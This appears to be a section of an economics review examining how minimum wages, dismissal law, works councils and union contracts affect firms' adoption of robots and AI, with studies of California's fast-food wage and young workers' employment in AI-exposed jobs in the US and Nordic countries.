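Patents provide some evidence that wages also influence which machines inventors develop. In *Automating Labor*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues searched machinery patents for words related to automation and estimated the wages that each inventing firm's customers were likely to pay their workers. A 1% rise in the wages of low-skilled workers led to at least 2% more automation patents. Higher wages for skilled workers tended to reduce them, probably because skilled workers run the machines. After Germany's Hartz reforms loosened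 its labor market in the early 2000s, firms that depended on German customers filed relatively fewer automation patents.

Amrita Nain and Yan Wang's *The Minimum Wage and Labor-Saving Innovation* (2025) looks at federal and state minimum wage increases in the United States between 1987 and 2017, which averaged 13.4%. Larger increases led to more automation patents from firms based in the state over the next two years, but had no effect on other patents. The effect appeared only in industries with many minimum-wage workers and in those with a lot of routine work. It held for federal increases, which a state's own economy is less likely to have caused.

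Nain and Wang also found that, after a minimum wage increase, a 10% rise in automation patents was associated with a fall of 1.6 percentage points in the share of jobs held by workers without a college education who did routine work. That fall is surprisingly large for a few more patents, because most inventions take years to reach the market and a firm can sell them in any state. Some of it may therefore reflect machines that firms in those industries were already buying. The two-year response is quicker than the four years Bena and colleagues found for dismissal law, although a firm may file a patent on work it had already begun.

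### Why total employment can hold steady

Many economists think moderate minimum wage increases eliminate few jobs. Dube and Lindner take this view in their survey of the research, *Minimum Wages in the 21st Century*. Economists usually measure the effect with the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in a group's employment for each 1% rise in its pay. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) calculated a median elasticity of −0.02 across 27 state increases since 2010. At that elasticity, a minimum wage that raises a group's pay by 10% reduces its employment by 0.2%.

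Neumark and others dispute this and find larger job losses. But even if Dube is right, minimum wages could still increase automation without noticeably reducing total employment, because so few firms automate. Suppose 1% of factories adopt robots, a 10% higher minimum wage raises this to 1.08%, and each additional adopter cuts half its staff. If the factories are all the same size, total employment falls by 0.04%, far too little for an employment study to detect.

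The two groups of studies also tend to cover different industries. Much of the employment research is about restaurants, which compete mainly with other restaurants nearby. A higher minimum wage affects all of them, so they can all raise prices. A factory in Ohio competes with factories in other states and countries that do not have to pay Ohio's minimum wage, so it has less room to raise prices and more to gain from using robots.

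Higher pay can also help an employer keep and attract staff. Many low-wage employers have some power to set pay, because their workers cannot easily find another job. Such an employer may hold pay down and put up with vacancies and frequent resignations. A minimum wage then raises pay without necessarily reducing employment. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, 2024) uses this power to explain why a seven-year rise in minimum wages to $15 substantially increased fast-food pay without job losses.

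Firms also take time to change their equipment, but employment studies often cover only a year or two. In Turkey, large firms gradually became more likely to import robots.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure employment, and their results don't show whether the factories that bought robots grew or shrank. Seamans, a co-author, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and called for retraining and help for workers who have to change jobs.

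### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains by 25%, from $16 to $20 an hour. Dube estimates that average pay in the industry rose by only about 7%. Smaller chains were exempt, and some workers already earned more than $16.

Dube's study and *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) use much the same official data to estimate what happened to jobs. The table puts their results on a common scale, using the 7% increase in pay that Dube found to convert between the two columns.

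| Estimate | Change in employment | Own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Dube, ordinary before-and-after comparison with other states | −1.3% | −0.19 |
| Dube, other states weighted to match California's earlier trend | −0.3% | −0.04 |
| Dube, full range of 32 estimates | −2.0% to +1.8% | −0.29 to +0.26 |
| Clemens and colleagues, after one year | −1.5% to −3% | −0.2 to −0.4 |
| Clemens and colleagues, after two years | −3.5% | −0.5 |

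Researchers disagree about whether the law eliminated few jobs or almost none. *Simply Can't Wait* (Pandit, 2025) gives a larger estimate. It estimates staffing by using location data to count mobile devices that stayed in a restaurant for more than four hours. The count fell by about 8% relative to full-service restaurants and shops. Shorter shifts could explain part of this drop, since an employee whose shift falls from five hours to three and a half is no longer counted but keeps the job.

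None of these estimates shows whether machines replaced anyone. Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) tries to test this using prices. An earlier version of Clemens and colleagues' study put the job loss in fast food at about 3.2%. A companion paper found that restaurant prices rose by 3.3% to 3.6% more in California than elsewhere, and that this should have made fast-food restaurants sell about 4% less. If machines had replaced people, jobs should have fallen by more than sales. Jobs fell by slightly less than the predicted drop in sales, so higher prices can explain the whole loss.

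The argument is sound but imprecise, because the 4% comes from an earlier estimate of how customers respond to prices, not from actual sales. If sales fell by only 2%, automation could explain some of the job losses. It could explain less if the losses were as small as Dube's estimate.

Dube also found that workers left their jobs less often. The estimated elasticities, between −1.7 and −4.2, imply that the rate of leaving fell by roughly 12% to 29%. A restaurant that planned to shrink its staff by not replacing people who resigned would therefore have to wait longer. In most fast-food restaurants the wait would still be short, because so many people leave each year. High turnover also makes dismissal law matter less there than in an office where people stay for decades.

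### Do wage floors reach the jobs that AI can do?

A minimum wage is more likely to be binding (higher than the employer would otherwise pay) in jobs that robots could do. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores American occupations by how far robots could do their tasks. The lowest-paid group scores 0.23 standard deviations above average, and the highest-paid group scores 0.65 below. The correlation between score and pay is moderate (−0.42), so there are many exceptions. By contrast, much of the work exposed to AI pays far more than any likely minimum wage.

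Jobs that are both low-paid and exposed to AI are mainly in fast food, shops and call centers. Whether a minimum wage raises pay in these jobs depends on local wages and the level of the minimum. A call center that pays $18 an hour is unaffected by the federal minimum of $7.25 or the $16 minimum that applied to most Californian employers in 2024. A $20 minimum for call centers, like California's for fast food, would raise its hourly pay by 11%. Dube puts $20 at about 77% of California's median hourly wage, so a general minimum at that level would affect many clerical jobs too.

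Raising the minimum wage can also raise pay that is already above it. After a quarter of the minimum wage increases that Ashenfelter and Jurajda studied, McDonald's restaurants paid the same amount above the minimum as before. A call center that pays $2 more than local fast-food restaurants might also raise its pay to keep that gap.

Even where a minimum wage raises pay, it may affect automation less than the falling price of AI does. Suppose a call-center agent costs $36,000 a year and AI could do the same work for $12,000. A 10% higher minimum wage would add $3,600 a year to the saving from AI. If the cost of running AI halves every year, it would fall by that amount in about six months, so the higher minimum wage would bring the switch forward by about that long. For a government that expects AI to take over call-center work within a few years anyway, losing the jobs six months sooner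 is a fairly small drawback to weigh against higher pay in the meantime.

Robots may also be a poor guide to which firms would respond to a higher minimum wage by adopting AI. In Turkey, small firms did not buy robots when wages rose, largely because of the fixed cost. A pizzeria can afford an AI phone service with a monthly fee. If installation is cheap, minimum wages could affect small firms' use of AI much more than their use of robots.

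A minimum wage can also slow the adoption of AI if AI lets less experienced, lower-paid workers do the job. Suppose a hotel pays experienced receptionists $22 an hour, and an AI system would allow beginners to do the work for $14. The system would save $8 an hour in wages, but with a minimum wage of $18 it would save only $4, which may not cover its cost. If it does not, the hotel keeps its experienced receptionists instead of replacing them with beginners.

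### AI at the drive-through

As of early December 2026, no study appears to have examined whether minimum wages lead firms to use AI for taking orders or serving customers. The research on California's fast-food minimum wage covers pay, prices and jobs, and Dube's data end in September 2025.

Restaurant chains' public statements about AI give little support to the idea that minimum wages decide whether they automate. McDonald's is testing Archy, a system that takes drive-through orders in English and Spanish with a claimed accuracy of more than 90%, according to *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026). The company says such tools make restaurants simpler to run and give employees more time for customers. Chick-fil-A's chief executive has ruled out replacing its order-takers because customers value the personal contact. Both chains employ people for similar work, often in the same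 states, so something other than the legal minimum wage must explain the difference. However, companies have good reasons not to say publicly that they want to save on wages, and a higher minimum could still make McDonald's keener to get the system working.

Quality has been a more obvious obstacle so far. In 2024, McDonald's ended an earlier test with IBM that had reached more than 100 restaurants, after customers posted videos of botched orders. If the system drove customers away, no plausible minimum wage would have made it worth keeping. Once a system works well, labor costs should have more influence on where a chain installs it first.

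California's $20 minimum wage would make a good test because it covers only large restaurant chains. Researchers could record when each restaurant starts using AI to take orders, then compare large chains' restaurants in California with the same chains' restaurants in other states. They could do the same for small chains, which the law exempts. If large chains adopt AI sooner in California and small ones do not, the $20 wage is the likely reason. If a chain switches all its restaurants at once, the comparison will show no difference between states, even if California's wage helped persuade its managers to switch.

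## Unions, works councils and automation

A firm can bargain with its employees' representatives, but it cannot negotiate the terms of a minimum wage or severance law. Representatives may have a say in whether the firm adopts a technology, how it uses it and what happens to the staff, so the cost they add depends on what the firm proposes.

Suppose an insurer could cut ten claims jobs with an AI system that costs €300,000 to install. If it dismisses all ten people at once, it saves €900,000 over three years but pays €500,000 in firing costs, so it gains €100,000 after paying for the system. The workers' representatives offer to support the system if jobs are cut only as people leave. If the ten leave at an even pace over two years, the savings fall to €600,000, but the insurer pays no firing costs and gains €300,000. Both sides prefer this deal. The people who would have applied for those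 ten jobs lose out, and nobody in the negotiation represents them.

### Rights to information, consultation and veto

Works councils are elected bodies inside firms and are separate from unions, though their members often belong to one (Brenscheidt, 2026, *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*). German unions bargain over pay and general conditions, while works councils deal with most matters inside the firm.

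A right to information means management must tell the council about its plans. A right to consultation means management must also hear the council's views before deciding. Codetermination is stronger because management needs the council's agreement to go ahead. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Codetermination also includes employees' seats on a company's supervisory board, which IG Metall's *Employees Have a Say* (2026) describes as the second level of codetermination.

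| | Germany | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who represents employees | A works council, if employees elect one, in workplaces with at least five permanent staff | Elected union bodies, if workers request them, in firms with more than 15 employees | A union, if the employer recognizes it or a majority votes for it |
| Information and consultation | New technology, among other matters | Dismissals, company transfers and safety | Few rights without a union |
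| Bargaining | Agreements on matters inside the firm | Hours, workloads, training and productivity gains | Pay and conditions |
| Veto | Working hours, monitoring and performance pay | Monitoring equipment, unless the labor inspectorate permits it | None in general; the employer can usually act alone after a deadlock |

A German works council has no general veto over buying a robot or an AI system, but it can veto the monitoring of employees. Because many AI systems record what their users do, this can give the council a say in the whole project. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) also describes a veto over dismissals that only a labor court can overrule. In practice this is closer to a power to delay, since an employer can give notice despite the council's objection.

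Many employees have no works council or union to represent them. In 2015, works councils covered 41% of German workers, but only 9% of those in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees. In the United States, nearly 90% of the workforce has no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

### Technology in European workplaces

*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union body, works council or similar body. After adjusting for country and industry, workplaces with such a body were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use digital tools for analyzing data.

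Most of that gap came from other differences between workplaces, above all size. With controls for size, age, staffing and competition, it shrank to 1.4 points for robots, which 7% of workplaces used on average, and 3.8 points for digital tools, which 45% used. Because the controls removed at least three-quarters of the original gap, something the survey did not measure, such as better management, could explain the rest. The results give no sign that representation reduces the use of technology, but they are weak evidence that representation increases it.

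Belloc and colleagues then examined how much influence representatives had on particular decisions. The table shows the percentage-point difference in technology use compared with workplaces that had no representation.

| Decision | Robots, little or no influence | Robots, moderate or great influence | Digital tools, little or no influence | Digital tools, moderate or great influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
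| Training | +0.9 (not significant) | +2.9 | +1.3 (not significant) | +8.0 |
| Work organization | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 (not significant) | +8.4 |
| Working time | +0.5 (not significant) | +3.9 | +1.2 (not significant) | +8.4 |
| Dismissals | +1.7 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +6.1 |

Belloc and colleagues conclude that representatives help firms retrain people and reorganize work, which makes the technology more useful. Their work is the main evidence that representation is associated with more automation where relations are cooperative. But the cause could run the other way, because a firm that installs new technology has to change its training and working hours, which gives representatives more decisions to influence.

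They also tested whether conflict drives automation. Past strikes did not explain the link between representation and technology, but the estimate for workplaces with both strikes and representation is too imprecise to be conclusive. For robots, its 95% range runs from about −7 to +6.5 points, far wider than the 1.4-point effect they were trying to explain.

Another test compared workplaces with and without regular staff meetings. Belloc and colleagues report that meetings account for the effect of representation, since the estimated effect was no longer significant. For robots, though, the estimate for workplaces without meetings was 2.1 points, higher than the original 1.4, and it lost significance only because the margin of error grew.

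The link between employee representation and robot use was stronger in countries with relatively low dismissal protection. If representatives encouraged automation by making staff harder to dismiss, the link should have been strongest where dismissal law was already strict. Workplaces that had cut jobs were also less likely to use robots, whether or not they had representatives.

### Italy's 15-employee threshold

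Italian workers can insist on a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues used this rule to compare about 1,200 firms just above the threshold with a similar number just below it. Firms with 14 and 17 employees should be much alike in other ways, so a sudden difference between the two groups is better evidence of cause and effect than the European survey provides.

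Being above the threshold raised the chance of having a representative body by 9.3 percentage points, more than doubling it. It also raised the share of firms investing in advanced digital tools by 5.7 points, the share of staff in training by 3.5 points and the share of firms with new production processes by 5.8 points. It had no clear effect on robots, which small firms rarely buy, or on hiring, departures or employment growth.

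The increase in digital investment is suspiciously large. Only about nine in every 100 firms gained a representative body because of the threshold. If those bodies alone caused a rise of 5.7 percentage points, they must have made the firms that gained them about 61 percentage points more likely to invest. That is barely possible, given that about a third of firms below the threshold invested.

Other rules probably contributed. Firms above the threshold also faced stricter rules on unfair dismissal, though reforms in 2012 and 2014 narrowed the difference. These firms could use a public scheme that tops up pay during a reorganization. Belloc and colleagues checked for the influence of these rules, but it is hard to rule out. Bena and colleagues, for example, found that dismissal protection alone increased process innovation in the United States.

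### Robots in German plants

German studies give less support to the idea that representation speeds up adoption. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) found that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology in 2016. The exception was workplaces where many people did physically demanding work, perhaps because employees there had more to gain from handing over their tasks.

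Findeisen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in robot adoption between plants with and without works councils. They estimated that works councils lowered the share of plants adopting robots between 2015 and 2018 by 0.4 percentage points. Only 1.6% of plants adopted robots in that period, so this would be a reduction of about a quarter.

The study is more informative about what happened to employees. It followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, pairing each worker in a plant that bought its first robots with a similar worker in a plant that had none. Either both plants in a pair had a works council or neither did, so the researchers could compare the effect of robots with and without a works council, from four years before adoption to three years after.

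In plants with a works council, robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at the plant. In plants without one, robots did not improve retention, and workers' chance of having any job fell by about 1 point after three years, or about 3 points for those aged 55 and over. Works councils also prevented pay cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose wages were about 3.5% higher than they would otherwise have been.

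Works councils increased staff retention only where replacement workers were easy to find. Where replacements were scarce, firms kept their staff with or without a works council. Works councils therefore seem to matter most when management has the least reason of its own to keep people.

Around the time they adopted robots, plants with works councils also made about seven fewer hires in the first half of the year than similar adopters without works councils. The average was 14 hires. Total employment did not differ. These plant comparisons are less reliable than the worker comparisons because they cover only about 200 plants and do not establish cause and effect. Still, they are consistent with the insurer's bargain, in which current staff keep their jobs and plants hire fewer outsiders.

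Training helps explain how firms managed with the staff they had. Before plants adopted robots, the share of employees in training was about 5 percentage points higher in those with works councils. The gap grew to 14.5 points during adoption, then fell to 7. The rise was similar for simple and skilled jobs.

### Hold-up and cooperation

Presidente's data on countries and industries suggest that firms buy robots partly to escape hold-up by workers with strong bargaining power. Belloc and colleagues offer nearly the opposite explanation, that workers who trust they will keep their jobs under a new system share what they know about the work and accept retraining, so the firm benefits from the system sooner.

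Both explanations could be right, because the studies measured different institutions. Presidente looked at national labor rights and union coverage, which strengthen workers in pay negotiations. Works councils and similar bodies usually have little say over pay. In Belloc and colleagues' survey, the link between representation and technology appeared only where employers and unions set wages mostly above the workplace level. Representatives who cannot demand a larger share of the profits pose less risk of hold-up, which leaves more room to cooperate. Presidente acknowledges that industry-level data cannot rule out the cooperative explanation.

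The German evidence mostly favors cooperation. Plants with works councils had about 12% higher output per worker than similar plants without them before adopting robots, and about 30% higher afterward. Findeisen and colleagues argue that the expected cost of displacing people leads plants with councils to reject robots that would bring only small gains. But the robots these plants chose also fit the hold-up theory. The share that worked behind a safety fence, apart from people, was 17 percentage points higher than at plants without councils. The share of cheap robots, which more often work alongside people, was 9 points lower, though this difference is not statistically significant. The researchers take the fenced robots as a sign of quality, but a firm worried about hold-up would also prefer machines that depend less on its workers.

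Cooperation is not guaranteed. In a 2022 survey of German firms, described in Stettes's *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, 56% said that new procedures and working methods often led to conflict at work.

### Works councils and AI

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes its subject as "largely unstudied." The best recent data come from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026), which reports a 2025 survey of 440 German firms with works councils. Of these firms, 62% used AI in regular operations. Works councils therefore do not prevent adoption, but the survey cannot show whether they slow it, because it included no firms without them.

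About half of the works councils had cooperative relations with management over new technology. The other half often had to fight for rights they already had by law. Although 53% took part in introducing technology, only 35% took part in planning it, which is when firms make many of the decisions that affect jobs.

Among the firms that used AI and saw productivity gains, 40% used some of the gains to reduce staff. Larger shares improved products and corrected errors (82%) or cut overtime (70%). The 40% figure is still high for firms where employees have unusually strong rights. Staff reductions can include posts left unfilled.

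The number of interviewed works councils with an agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, or from about 2% to 13%. Part of the rise could come from a change in the sample, but the number also rose from 2 to 12 among firms surveyed in both years. One German agreement in a collection by the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a political foundation, sets up an AI ethics board to oversee compliance.

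Works councils' right to be involved also gives firms a reason to avoid the word "AI." According to the interviews in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), German firms may play down the AI in personnel software to escape the works council's scrutiny. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, 28% of works councils had disputes with management over what counts as AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The law lets works councils bring in outside experts on AI at the firm's expense, but only 17% had done so.

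*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) examined employees' individual influence at work rather than their formal representation. It used 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, 12% of whom used generative AI at work. Use was higher in occupations with more AI exposure, and this link was stronger among employees who had more say in their workplace's decisions. Having a say might make people more willing to try AI. But the study measured things like being able to apply one's own ideas, which depend on a person's job and manager as much as on any works council, so it only indirectly supports the idea that representation helps adoption.

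### How common agreements on AI are

Few unions in Europe's service industries had an agreement that addressed AI by 2024. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* reports that 20% of the unions surveyed had one, while 42% were discussing or negotiating the subject. These are shares of unions, so they do not show how many agreements mention AI or how many workers those agreements cover.

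The 20% figure also rests on a small sample. The survey covered 148 union representatives in 32 countries, but the 20% is based on 90 responses, according to WageIndicator's *Collective bargaining practices on AI and algorithmic management in European services sectors*. That makes about 18 unions with an agreement. Another 69% had none.

Existing agreements may do little to stop employers from replacing workers with AI. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* reports that the unions' most common priorities were data protection, privacy, automated decisions and the right to challenge them. A clause that lets employees challenge a shift schedule written by AI, for example, does not stop the firm from replacing the person who used to write it.

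### The Hollywood writers and the East Coast dockworkers

Two American contracts, both of which followed strikes, deal more directly with the replacement of workers. The Writers Guild of America's agreement with the film and television studios was reached in September 2023 and ran until May 1, 2026. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf coasts, has a six-year contract that runs until September 30, 2030.

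| | Writers' agreement of 2023 | Dockworkers' contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Writers of films and scripted series for the studios that signed | Workers who handle containers and vehicles at ports from Maine to Texas |
| What is barred | Treating AI as a writer, requiring writers to use generative AI, and giving them AI-generated text without telling them | Fully automated terminals, and equipment that works without human involvement |
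| What is allowed | Writers may use AI if the studio consents, and studios may ask writers to work from AI-generated text | Semi-automated equipment, once the two sides have settled staffing and job protection |

The writers' agreement reduced what studios could gain by generating text with AI, though it did not ban the practice. Suppose a studio would pay $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the agreement, it could generate a rough draft with AI, hire a writer to fix it and save $60,000. Under the agreement, AI output did not count as literary material or source material, so it could not reduce the writer's credit or pay, which would still be $100,000.

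A separate clause set a minimum of three to six writers for most series, depending on the length of the season. Without it, a studio could have followed the AI clauses and still used AI to make do with a smaller team. The agreement left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, as Marciniak (2026) also notes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. The union reserved the right to challenge the practice. Other unions can use the contract as a model. Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining* describes an online database of such clauses that includes the writers' limits on generative AI.

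The dockworkers' contract protects jobs more directly. It keeps the previous contract's ban on full automation. The main dispute in the last round of bargaining was over semi-automated cranes, which stack containers by themselves but need a person for some moves. Employers gained more freedom to install them in return for guaranteeing union jobs alongside the new equipment.

A staffing guarantee can remove most of the labor savings from automation. If one person could supervise four semi-automated cranes but the contract required one person for each, a terminal would save nothing on operators. It would buy the cranes only if they moved containers faster or fit more of them into the yard. The port could then modernize without shrinking its workforce, but its customers would lose part of the possible cost reduction.

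The same contract raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. A raise that large would normally give employers a strong reason to automate, but the ban stops them from acting on it fully. When the contract expires in 2030, employers will have more to gain from automation than when they signed it, so the union may find the ban harder to renew.

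## Fewer new hires instead of layoffs

Dockworkers' unions and German works councils bargain for people who already have jobs. If automation mainly reduces hiring, the people who lose out are outsiders, many of them young.

German factories that installed robots cut hiring instead of laying off workers. In *German Robots* (2017), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014, roughly 275,000 in total, and that new service jobs offset the loss. Robots did not raise the risk of job loss for existing manufacturing workers. Those most exposed to robots were more likely than others to stay with their employer, though not always in the same role. The whole decline in manufacturing jobs came from factories creating fewer jobs for young people entering the labor market.

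Dismissal law and works councils may both have contributed, but factories also have other reasons to keep experienced staff. The United States is a better test because dismissal is cheap there. If firing costs were the only reason to cut hiring instead of staff, American employers would respond to AI mainly with layoffs.

### American payrolls

Employers also seem to have cut hiring so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure.

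Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the rest, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Total employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the totals alone show little sign of trouble.

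The shortfall of young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more departures. After 2022, young people became less likely to resign or be laid off, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. Base pay hardly changed. There may be exceptions, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman and others that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

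The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points relative to other occupations, while collaborative use had no such association.

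Without controls, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. With further controls for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect them most because it is good at what colleges teach, and the data fit both explanations.

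The gap between exposed and less exposed jobs was already fluctuating before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their numbers as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole decline.

### Why at-will employers might cut hiring

In the simple calculation for the insurer with 100 claims handlers, a firm that can dismiss people cheaply lays off 30 as soon as the AI system arrives. American firms have several reasons to hire fewer people instead. Dismissal is cheap there but not free, and Coatanlem and Coste put the average cost in large restructuring plans at about seven months' salary. Leaving a junior post empty requires no severance pay, and because young people change jobs often, a firm that stops replacing those who leave shrinks quickly.

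AI may also be a better substitute for beginners than for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it can replace codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, more easily than skills people learn through practice. A software company might then keep its experienced developers regardless of dismissal law and hire fewer juniors to write routine code.

A drop in hiring can overstate how much less firms want young workers, because some of the drop may come from changes in who applies. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) describes Swiss research by Goller and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT came out, young people searched less for apprenticeships in occupations that rely heavily on language and thinking skills. The number of signed contracts did not fall at first, but the quality of applicants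 did.

### Large firms in Europe and the United States

If strict dismissal law made the hiring problem much worse, Europe should show a larger decline than the United States. *Across the Atlantic*, a paper by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues posted at MIT in February 2026, compares the two using online résumés from 2,150 large companies in the EU and 3,907 in the United States. It measures how employment in occupations more exposed to AI changed relative to less exposed ones within the same firm and month, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not affect the result.

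By October 2025, the changes since October 2022 relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations were as follows:

| Level and exposure | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level, second most exposed fifth | −2.8% | −2.8% |
| Entry level, most exposed fifth | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Junior level, second most exposed fifth | −5.0% | −5.1% |
| Junior level, most exposed fifth | −4.0% | −5.3% |

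The declines are nearly the same, which is evidence against a large effect of dismissal law in either direction. But European firms use less AI, partly because of strict dismissal rules if Canton is right. The similar declines could therefore mean that each European firm that adopts AI cuts junior jobs by more, or equally that AI explains only part of the decline in both places.

The comparison is also rough. It treats the EU as one place, although dismissal law varies widely within it. Multinational companies appear in both samples, and a head office that decides to hire fewer juniors may apply the policy everywhere. The comparison leaves out small firms, which account for many jobs in countries such as Italy.

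The way the team measured exposure is another weakness. They tried three measures on a small sample of American companies and chose the one whose ranking best matched employment declines. That measure is based partly on the tone of news coverage. Choosing it this way made them more likely to find a link between exposure and falling employment. It should have less effect on the difference between the EU and the United States, since they used the same measure for both.

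### Conflicting results from the Nordic countries

The Nordic countries have payroll registers that cover nearly every employee. Researchers there have used this better data to run the American analysis, and their results disagree.

Sweden's results look most like those of the United States. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues report in the online publication ProMarket that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025, relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of workers aged 31 to 49 barely changed. Most of the decline among young workers came from fewer hires, and the change in departures was about a quarter as large.

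The Swedish researchers connect this to the country's last-in, first-out rule, which makes it hard to dismiss long-serving staff. But the rule protects young workers least, because an employer that needs to shrink would normally have to dismiss its newest employees first. It therefore does little to explain why firms kept the juniors they already had. An earlier version of the American study is more comparable to the Swedish estimate because it also compared jobs within firms. It found a 13% decline by July 2025, more than twice the Swedish figure, in a country with much weaker protection.

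In Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no such decline in tax records covering about 1.29 million private-sector workers a month through September 2025. Employment of people in their twenties fell slightly, but by about the same amount in occupations with low and high exposure to AI. Within firms, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose a little, if it changed at all. AI use is common in Finland, where 37% of employed people had used generative AI for work in 2025.

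Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finland's stricter dismissal rules may lead firms to retrain staff or wait for them to leave, whereas American firms can dismiss people and hire others with AI skills. That might explain a difference in layoffs, but it doesn't explain why Finnish firms kept hiring young people, since a firm that shrinks by waiting for people to leave should hire less. They also point out that Denmark has weak dismissal protection but has had no AI-related restructuring like that in the United States.

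Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to employment records. It ruled out effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell across Denmark, much as it did in the United States, but workplaces that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. The cause could be something other than AI, or firms without chatbots may have hired less because they expected to use AI later.

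In American research that also identified adopters, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum instead found that junior employment fell by 9% to 10% at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, mostly because of slower hiring. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work, which probably picks out more ambitious users than a survey about chatbots does. Dismissal is fairly easy in both countries, so the law probably doesn't explain the difference.

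### Norway before and after spring 2025

Norway has strong employment protection and the highest workplace use of generative AI in Europe, at 35% of workers in 2025 against an EU average of 15%, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied all Norwegian employees from 2015 to March 2025 using three methods. For 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, the estimated effects were negative but small and statistically insignificant.

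They also repeated the analysis using a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT. For most age groups, the estimates were larger with the false date than with the real one, which suggests that at least part of the apparent decline began before generative AI. This would be hard to detect with only a year or two of earlier data.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses eleven more months of data, through February 2026. Among private-sector workers aged 21 to 30, employment grew about 2% more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth after October 2022, but the difference was not significant. New hires showed no clear pattern either.

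The result changed when they copied the American design more closely and looked only at full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms that existed throughout the period. The most and least exposed groups moved together until early 2025. A gap opened that spring and reached about 30% by February 2026. The American team had found a gap of about 14% with a similar method, using data through September 2025.

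Facius and Iacono's data end just as this gap begins, so their study cannot rule it out. But the gap may not be reliable, because the two groups had also diverged before ChatGPT, and a decline of that size among 22- to 25-year-olds is hard to reconcile with no decline among people in their twenties generally. A few more months of data would help show whether the gap lasts.

Even the finding of no effect for the wider age group is less certain than it looks. The ordinary margin of error is about −2% to +7%. If the groups could have diverged as much after ChatGPT's release as they did before it, the range widens to between −38% and +74%, which includes every estimate from the United States and Sweden.

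| Study | Dismissal protection | Data end | Young workers in exposed jobs, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Weak | June 2026 | −19% |
| Lodefalk and colleagues, Sweden | Strong for long-serving staff | First half of 2025 | −5.5% |
| Kauhanen and Rouvinen, Finland | Near the OECD average | September 2025 | No lasting difference |
| Facius and Iacono, Norway | Strong | March 2025 | Small decline (not significant) |
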